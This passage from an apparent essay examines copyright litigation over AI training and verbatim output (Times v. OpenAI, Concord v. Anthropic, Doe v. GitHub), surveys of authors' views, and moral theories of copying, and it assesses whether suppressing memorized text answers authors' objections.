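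The damages at stake also depend on which copies a court treats as infringing. For each infringed work that was registered in time, US law allows a court to award at least $750, or less if the infringer was innocent, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. If 1,200 outputs each infringed a different article, the $750 minimum would total $900,000. The publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of their articles in training, for which the same minimum would total $4.7 billion. Although OpenAI disputes who owns many of the articles and whether damages should apply to each one separately, the copies made in training are a far greater financial risk than the occasional copied passage.

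### What testers could force out

Both sides also tested the models directly. In one study, OpenAI's expert entered prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This suggests that the model doesn't reproduce the typical article, but a sample of that size could easily have missed a few exceptions. If the model could reproduce 0.4% of the 10.8 million articles in the case, or roughly 45,000, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

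The expert then used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered an average of 2.3% of their text. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, as well as models that OpenAI had not released and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each. For the Times's six million articles, 2.6% would be about 157,000.

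OpenAI compares the 4.4%, which is an average, with the 16% in the Google Books case, which was the most that researchers recovered from any book. An average can be low even if the model reproduces a few articles almost in full, so it would be fairer to compare the 16% with the publishers' best results.

The longest result for books involves OpenAI. The authors' expert obtained 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the novel, after 5.3 million prompts. Most of the prompts supplied text from the books and asked the model to continue.

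### Realistic use or the worst case

Matthew Sag thinks courts should give most weight to what models do in ordinary use. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he calls memorization interesting for researchers but "mostly irrelevant" to fair use, regardless of what determined testers can extract.

The US government would separate the two questions even more sharply. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which the Department of Justice filed on September 1 and which does not bind Stein, argues that training is a separate use that shows nothing to the public. The government accepts that reproducing an article in an answer may not be transformative, but thinks courts should judge each such output separately. It argues that a "tiny sliver of anomalous reconstructive outputs" could not justify an order that shuts down training or a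 model's other outputs. It also argues that requiring licenses would hamper innovation and disadvantage American companies against foreign competitors.

Sag broadly supports the government's position but considers the separation too absolute. He imagines a developer that trains a model only on the *Harry Potter* novels and sells a system that reliably produces close imitations of them. A court could hardly ignore those outputs when deciding why the developer had copied the books. He would therefore let outputs count against training if infringement were common in ordinary operation. ChatGPT's rate of about one conversation in a million would be far too low to meet that condition.

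Much of the disagreement over verbatim output can be resolved by specifying what the evidence is meant to prove. To decide whether ChatGPT takes readers away from the Times, a court needs to know what users actually receive. Output from prompts that supply pages of a novel is poor evidence of lost sales, because anyone who can write those prompts already has the novel. If the question is whether the weights contain a copy, forced extraction is the right test and conversation logs are nearly useless. If the claim is that a particular answer infringed, neither the extraction rate nor the rate in ordinary use settles it, because an answer that reproduces an article can infringe however rare such answers are.

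Relying on realistic use also has a weakness, because the developer controls much of how the model is used. A company could win a fair-use case with a good filter and later loosen it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup allowed for this by leaving the authors free to sue if infringing output ever reached users. For an open-weight model, there may be no central record of conversations from which to measure realistic use.

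Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein allowed 56 outside briefs on November 6. Kang (2026) counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. At least 44 of the briefs discuss market dilution, a harm that doesn't require copied output.

According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training the models was probably fair use but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. The goldfish loss can't prevent that kind of copying, because the text comes from the web page and not from the model's weights.

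### Song lyrics and Claude

Verbatim output matters more in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought in 2023. People often want the exact words of a song, and a whole lyric fits into one answer. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, and that neither was fair use (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)).

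The two sides had already settled part of the dispute over safeguards. In an agreement that Lee approved in January 2025, Anthropic promised to keep its existing protections against lyric output and apply them to new models. The publishers can notify the company if the protections fail. The agreement did not settle whether the training was lawful or who was responsible for earlier outputs.

In April 2026 Anthropic asked Lee to find that training on the lyrics was fair use, and argued that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers replied in August that Anthropic had no justification for copying their lyrics, because the company itself had said it had no particular need for them. They also argued that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the songs (PayAuthors, *Publishers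 answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

Anthropic answered in September that building a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the web, and that it had collected lyrics only as a byproduct, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). This reasonably explains why lyrics were in the data, but it is a less convincing reason to keep them, since a company that can recognize lyrics well enough to block them in answers could probably have removed many of them before training. In *ROSS*, the Third Circuit asked whether the developer needed the material or merely found it convenient. That question would be difficult for Anthropic here, although the ruling does not bind Lee.

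EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on October 21 without ruling. At another hearing, apparently on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories could affect the result. If the publishers' own investigators asked for a lyric, Anthropic can argue that the owner authorized the copy. That argument fails if an ordinary customer asked for the lyric, and Anthropic would have an even weaker case for blaming a customer who asked for an original song and received an existing one.

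The same publishers have a separate suit against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes it as a $3 billion case about sheet music and songbooks. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the publishers' claims in early November 2026 but let them file an amended complaint. That ruling did not decide the fair-use motions over the 499 songs.

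### Who is responsible for an output

Anthropic's argument about users relies on the rule that only someone who causes the copying can be a direct infringer. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programs on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the record button, not the company, made the copy. On Anthropic's argument, someone who asks Claude for a lyric likewise makes the copy, and Anthropic only supplies the system.

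The analogy is strongest when a user pastes in half a lyric and asks for the rest. But a cable customer chooses a particular program, while a chatbot's user may not know that the answer copies anything. The publishers alleged in their 2023 complaint that Claude responded to a request for a song about the death of Buddy Holly with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie". The user chose only the subject, and Anthropic's choice of training data and method determined whether the model could reproduce McLean's lyrics. The Munich court took this view in the OpenAI case and held the company responsible because GEMA had used simple prompts.

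If the user is the direct infringer, the developer may still be liable for helping. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable merely for selling a device that had substantial lawful uses. A group of copyright scholars cites that case in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in *Concord* to argue that developing such a technology is different from what people later do with it. But a company can be liable if it encourages infringement, under *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), or if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to stop.

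Safeguards can therefore both help and hurt a developer. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for lyrics is not encouraging people to ask for them. But its ability to block lyrics also shows that it has some control over what users receive. A developer is best off with safeguards that work, since a weak filter may prove control without preventing much copying.

Users can also be liable, because copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge or intent. A novelist who publishes a passage from a chatbot can infringe the copyright in a book they have never heard of. Someone who only reads a lyric at home is much less likely to face a claim.

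### Near-identical code and missing notices

Publishers and programmers have also sued under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to remove copyright notices, authors' names and similar information if they have reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. A model that reproduces a program without its license notice, or an article without its byline, might seem to violate this rule.

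In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers made this claim about the programming assistant Copilot. The trial judge dismissed it in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He also noted that a study they cited had found such copying rare in ordinary use. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on September 16, 2026. The next day, Anthropic told Judge Lee that the decision supported dismissing the music publishers' claim under the same law, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

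The news publishers say OpenAI removed bylines and copyright notices at an earlier stage, when it extracted text from web pages for training. OpenAI answers that its software was meant to find usable prose, not to remove notices. It also denies that ChatGPT conceals where copied text comes from. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's expert reviewed the 68 alleged copies and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63.

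In *GitHub*, the trial judge required an identical copy before a programmer could sue over a missing copyright notice. That rule would reward developers whose filters block exact copies but let near-verbatim ones through, although the programmer could still sue for ordinary copyright infringement.

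## Whether suppression answers the ethical objections

A ruling for or against a developer doesn't settle whether authors have a legitimate complaint. Training can be lawful and still wrong an author, just as a student who hands in a Keats poem as their own has cheated without infringing copyright, because the poem is in the public domain. Conversely, someone who photocopies an out-of-print book whose owner nobody can trace may infringe copyright without hurting anyone.

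### Which complaints depend on the output

Authors who oppose unlicensed training usually have several complaints. Developers used their books without asking, paid them nothing and give them no credit. The models may also draw readers away from their books or reproduce their words.

The complaint about consent would remain even if a model never repeated a sentence, because it concerns the developer's decision to use the book. Some novels now carry a statement on the copyright page that forbids AI training. *Don't train your model on my novel* describes these statements as probably unenforceable but still useful evidence of what authors want. People who write for free object too. *FicSim* (2025) reports that fan-fiction communities were dismayed to learn that some of their stories were in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The FicSim researchers wanted such stories for their own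 dataset, so they wrote to each author to ask permission.

A developer might answer that people who post their work online have tacitly agreed to let others use it. The Prindle Institute's *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* argues that they couldn't have agreed to a use they had never heard of. Permission for one use also may not extend to a later one. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports that almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted developers to ask first, and that their answers could change as the technology advanced. But a critic can attack a published book and a library can lend it without the author's consent, so anyone who objects to training without consent needs a reason to treat it differently.

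The complaint that authors go unpaid doesn't depend on the model's output either. The blog Copyhype points out that AI companies pay their engineers, chip makers and power suppliers, and argues that authors supply an equally critical input. The comparison is imperfect, because any number of developers can train on the same novel at once, which isn't true of a chip. But if novelists' work is part of what makes a model valuable, it seems unfair that they are the only contributors who go unpaid.

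Many people want credit for authors even when a model copies nothing. Pew Research Center asked 10,133 US adults when AI programs should have to credit their sources (*Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources*, 2024). Of those surveyed, 75% wanted credit for an answer that matches a journalist's text almost word for word, 67% for text in the style of a current author, and 60% for a summary of information about the US population.

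A model can displace authors without copying their text, by writing novels that compete with theirs. Only the complaint about reproduced wording depends entirely on the model's output, and suppression answers it to the extent that the methods work.

### What authors and the public say

Surveys find widespread opposition to training without permission, but the figures vary with the sample and the question. YouGov (2024) asked 12,841 US adults whether AI companies should be allowed to train on "the open internet, which includes large amounts of copyrighted data". Of these, 44% were against, 20% were in favor and 36% had no clear view.

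Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, report much stronger opposition. When they asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent", 90% of 212 members of the public said no, as did 64% of 76 AI researchers and industry professionals. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so YouGov's figure is probably a better guide to public opinion, at least in the United States.

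Two British polls show how much the results depend on the question asked. The technology trade association CCIA commissioned a poll about letting models "learn from publicly available online content", and its *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026) reports that supporters outnumbered opponents by 14 percentage points. Cambridge University Press, a publisher, commissioned a YouGov poll of 2,221 adults about whether companies should pay for the content they use, and 67% were in favor and 9% against, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. Each sponsor got a result that suited it, though someone could consistently support both positions.

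Almost all authors want payment, but they disagree about whether it would be enough. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024 for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*. Of the respondents, 91% called it somewhat or completely unfair to train AI on writers' and illustrators' work "without compensation", but 79% would not allow training on their existing work even if a company paid them.

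British writers seem more willing. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* describes a survey of 13,574 members of a society that collects licensing fees for authors. Many would accept training if developers asked permission (91%), paid fairly (96%) and gave credit (87%). But these members may be unusually open to licensing, and the survey asked them to name conditions rather than answer yes or no.

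None of these researchers asked whether authors would still object if a model could never repeat their words. The Authors Guild came closest in a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 writers, 96% of whom said that developers should have to get writers' consent and pay them. If authors could control whether outputs used their work, and were paid extra for any substantial, identifiable use, 38% would license it for training and 33% would not. If the company couldn't block significant use of the work, or prompts asking for imitations, 78% would refuse. Control over outputs therefore matters a great deal to authors, but as one condition of a paid license. They also want control over imitation, which the goldfish loss doesn't prevent.

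Surveys are weaker evidence of actual harm. *IFRRO Releases New Study on AI, Copyright Issues* (Albanese, 2026) reports that more than 90% of nearly 2,000 respondents worldwide agreed that generative AI had directly reduced rightsholders' earnings. IFRRO represents organizations that collect copyright fees, and at least one of them encouraged its members to respond. Liang and colleagues asked authors about their own experience in 2024, and only 7% were certain they had lost work to AI.

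### The comparison with human readers

The moral case for suppression starts from what readers owe authors. A doctor who learned from a textbook doesn't owe its author a share of her fees. A novelist who learned to write dialogue by reading Elmore Leonard owes Leonard's estate nothing, provided he doesn't publish Leonard's sentences as his own. If authors have a claim only to their expression, a model that passes on facts, ideas and skills, but not that expression, uses only what any reader is free to use.

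A broader claim, that learning from a text gives its author a stake in whatever the learner produces, would have strange results. The Prindle Institute's essay gives the example of a teacher who writes a guide to philosophical writing for a class. Under the broader claim, the teacher would own part of the students' later work.

Perault (2026), writing on behalf of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that anyone who can access information legally may analyze it and build on it. This argument depends on legal access. The doctor, or her library, paid for the textbook, so even on this argument Anthropic owed the authors in *Bartz* the price of a copy, however little Claude repeated.

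One reply is that a model works on a different scale. A novelist might write thirty books in a lifetime, while a model could produce thirty in a day. Scale doesn't usually make a harmless act wrong, and it also multiplies the benefit to users, but some customs work only because people are slow. Nobody minds if a walker picks blackberries beside a public path, but a company that strips every hedge with machines leaves nothing for anyone else. Letting readers learn for free may similarly be acceptable partly because each reader can do little with what they learn, and suppressing verbatim output doesn't reduce how much a model can produce.

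The developer's commercial purpose is a weaker reason to treat it differently from a human reader, because doctors and novelists also earn money from what they have read. Some artists still care about profit. In a survey of about 250 artists described in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), 22% thought it fair to receive nothing as long as nobody used their work for profit, and another 20% would donate their work freely. The first group might object less to Apertus, which Swiss universities released openly, than to a commercial model that reproduced just as little of its training data.

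A more promising difference is that a reader is a person and a model is a product. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) discusses an argument by James McIntyre. If authors had a broad right over every use of their work, a reader's freedom of thought would usually outweigh it, but a model has no such freedom, so authors could still forbid training. McIntyre doubts that authors have such a broad right, and his argument explains only why readers would be exempt from it, not whether it exists. People who use models also have freedom of thought, and restricting training limits what they can learn from a chatbot, although they could still read the books.

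McIntyre prefers a comparison with galleries, which can admit visitors but ban cameras. A website can likewise admit readers but ban the programs that collect training data. Bozenhard objects that this protects the website's owner, who may not be the author. Meta, for example, has trained AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out.

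Bozenhard proposes that creators have an "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. We can blame a plagiarist, praise James Joyce for his use of the *Odyssey* and ask either of them to justify what they did. We can't do this with a model, and Bozenhard thinks this difference could support a right to restrict AI training without restricting human learning. But we can ask the model's developer to justify how it uses other people's work. Bozenhard replies that the responsibility might then be spread across too many people. This is unconvincing, since companies often answer for products that thousands of people helped to make. A developer that tries to keep authors' wording out of its model is accepting part of this responsibility. But inspirational responsibility also includes recognition and attribution, which suppression doesn't provide.

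### Three accounts of why copying is wrong

Some philosophers, following John Locke, think people deserve to own what they produce by their labor. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) draws on this tradition to argue that image generators involve an unethical kind of labor theft. On this view, suppression changes little. If a biographer spends years in archives, the developer of a model that retains her discoveries benefits from that work even if the model reproduces none of her prose. But a rival biographer is also allowed to use her discoveries without paying her. Anyone who thinks labor alone gives her a claim against the developer has to explain why she has none against the rival.

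Drassinower (2015), in *What's Wrong with Copying?*, treats a book as an act of communication. He argues that copying it without permission takes over another person's speech, which he calls "compelled speech". According to IP Osgoode's summary of one of his talks, this explains why two authors who independently write the same work don't infringe each other's rights, and why critics may copy a work to comment on it.

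Suppression carries the most moral weight under this account. Copying a novel into a training set does not communicate it to an audience, so if the model never outputs the novelist's words, nobody has made her speak. But the same reasoning seems to excuse training on a pirated copy, which suggests that the account leaves out part of what authors object to.

The legal scholar Carys Craig raised a different objection, according to York University's report of the discussion: if someone repeats an author's words without naming the author, the public has no reason to connect the two, so the result is closer to forced silence than to compelled speech. Her objection fits a chatbot that explains a historian's original theory in new words without mentioning the historian. Suppression doesn't restore the historian's name, and it removes phrases that might have led a reader to the historian's work.

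A third account, especially influential in the United States, is that copyright exists to encourage people to write. On this account, training is objectionable only if it reduces what authors can expect to earn from future work. If ChatGPT copies text in about one conversation in a million, verbatim output is a small threat to their income, and suppressing it does little to preserve their incentive to write. Competition from AI-generated books may be a larger threat, but suppression doesn't prevent it.

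The incentive account also gives authors no direct claim to payment for books they have already written, since money paid now can't have encouraged them to write those books. *Copyright & AI* (2026), by the picture agency trade body CEPIC, reports that a study for the European Parliament takes this view. The study favors statutory licensing, in which the law permits a use but requires payment for it. This would address the objection about payment but override the one about consent, and most of the Australian authors said that payment would not change their minds.

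### Hidden use and lost credit

Suppression can also make things worse for authors by hiding a developer's use of their work. The New York Times and GEMA could support their claims with text that OpenAI's models had reproduced. An author who finds nothing recognizable in a model's output may never learn that the developer used their book, and so can't object or ask for payment.

Most authors would have little evidence that a model was trained on their work even without suppression, so suppression takes little away from them. A lesser-known novelist would probably find none of her sentences in the output of an unsuppressed model. In the British survey, 77% of authors didn't know whether developers had trained on their work, and only 17% of the Australian authors were certain either way. Journalists at *The Atlantic* later published a searchable database of the pirated books Meta had used,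 and Liang and colleagues think authors might answer differently now.

Disclosure of training data would therefore be much better evidence than accidental copying, and a developer can disclose its data whether or not it suppresses verbatim output. In the survey of artists, 81% thought developers should have to disclose in detail what they train on. The European Parliament has called for a rule that would presume infringement if a developer doesn't disclose its training data, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*. Until developers disclose their data, the objection stands. The tests of the goldfish loss showed that an expert can often detect which texts a model trained on, but only with access to the model's probabilities, which few authors have.

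Payment schemes can also work without traces in the output. Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) reports that Australian focus groups in May 2026 liked the idea of a capped fee, modeled on radio, that AI companies would pay and a scheme would share among artists. In a later group, someone asked whether each creator would get "like, one cent". Among surveyed Australian authors who would accept money for training on their existing books, half wanted at least A$1,000 per work. At that price, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would cost about A$200 million, not far above the US$100 million Meta once discussed spending on licenses. But most of the authors surveyed would have refused.

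The Australian government, by contrast, plans to let AI companies train on authors' work without a license, according to the Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026).

If suppression succeeds, a fee for each recognizable use in an answer, which the Authors Guild's survey offered as an extra payment, would bring authors almost nothing. A compensation scheme would therefore have to pay them for the use of their work in training. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a separate legal right over AI training, noting that a chatbot can paraphrase news articles without infringing copyright and still draw readers away from publishers.

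### Users who need the exact words

Suppression makes it harder for people to get accurate quotations from a model. A reviewer may quote a line from a new novel, and anyone may reprint all of *Middlemarch*, but the goldfish loss skips tokens in both. A 20-word quotation has about 27 tokens, and training with $k = 4$ skips about seven of them. If the model has memorized the rest and predicts each skipped token correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole quotation right about half the time. If its accuracy on each skipped token is only 50%, that falls to less than 1% of the time.

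Famous lines are safer because they appear in many texts, but a sentence from an obscure Victorian sermon would be harder to find.

A wrong quotation can also harm the author. If a chatbot quotes a historian and fills the gaps with its own words, it attributes to her something she never wrote. On Drassinower's account, this seems at least as bad as repeating her real words without permission.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using the ordinary loss for books they know to be in the public domain. For other works, a chatbot could look up the passage, quote it and link to the source, which would also credit the author. This would require lawful access to the text and an output filter that allows short quotations. The developer would also have to stop users from assembling a whole chapter from many short requests, as Google does with its book snippets.
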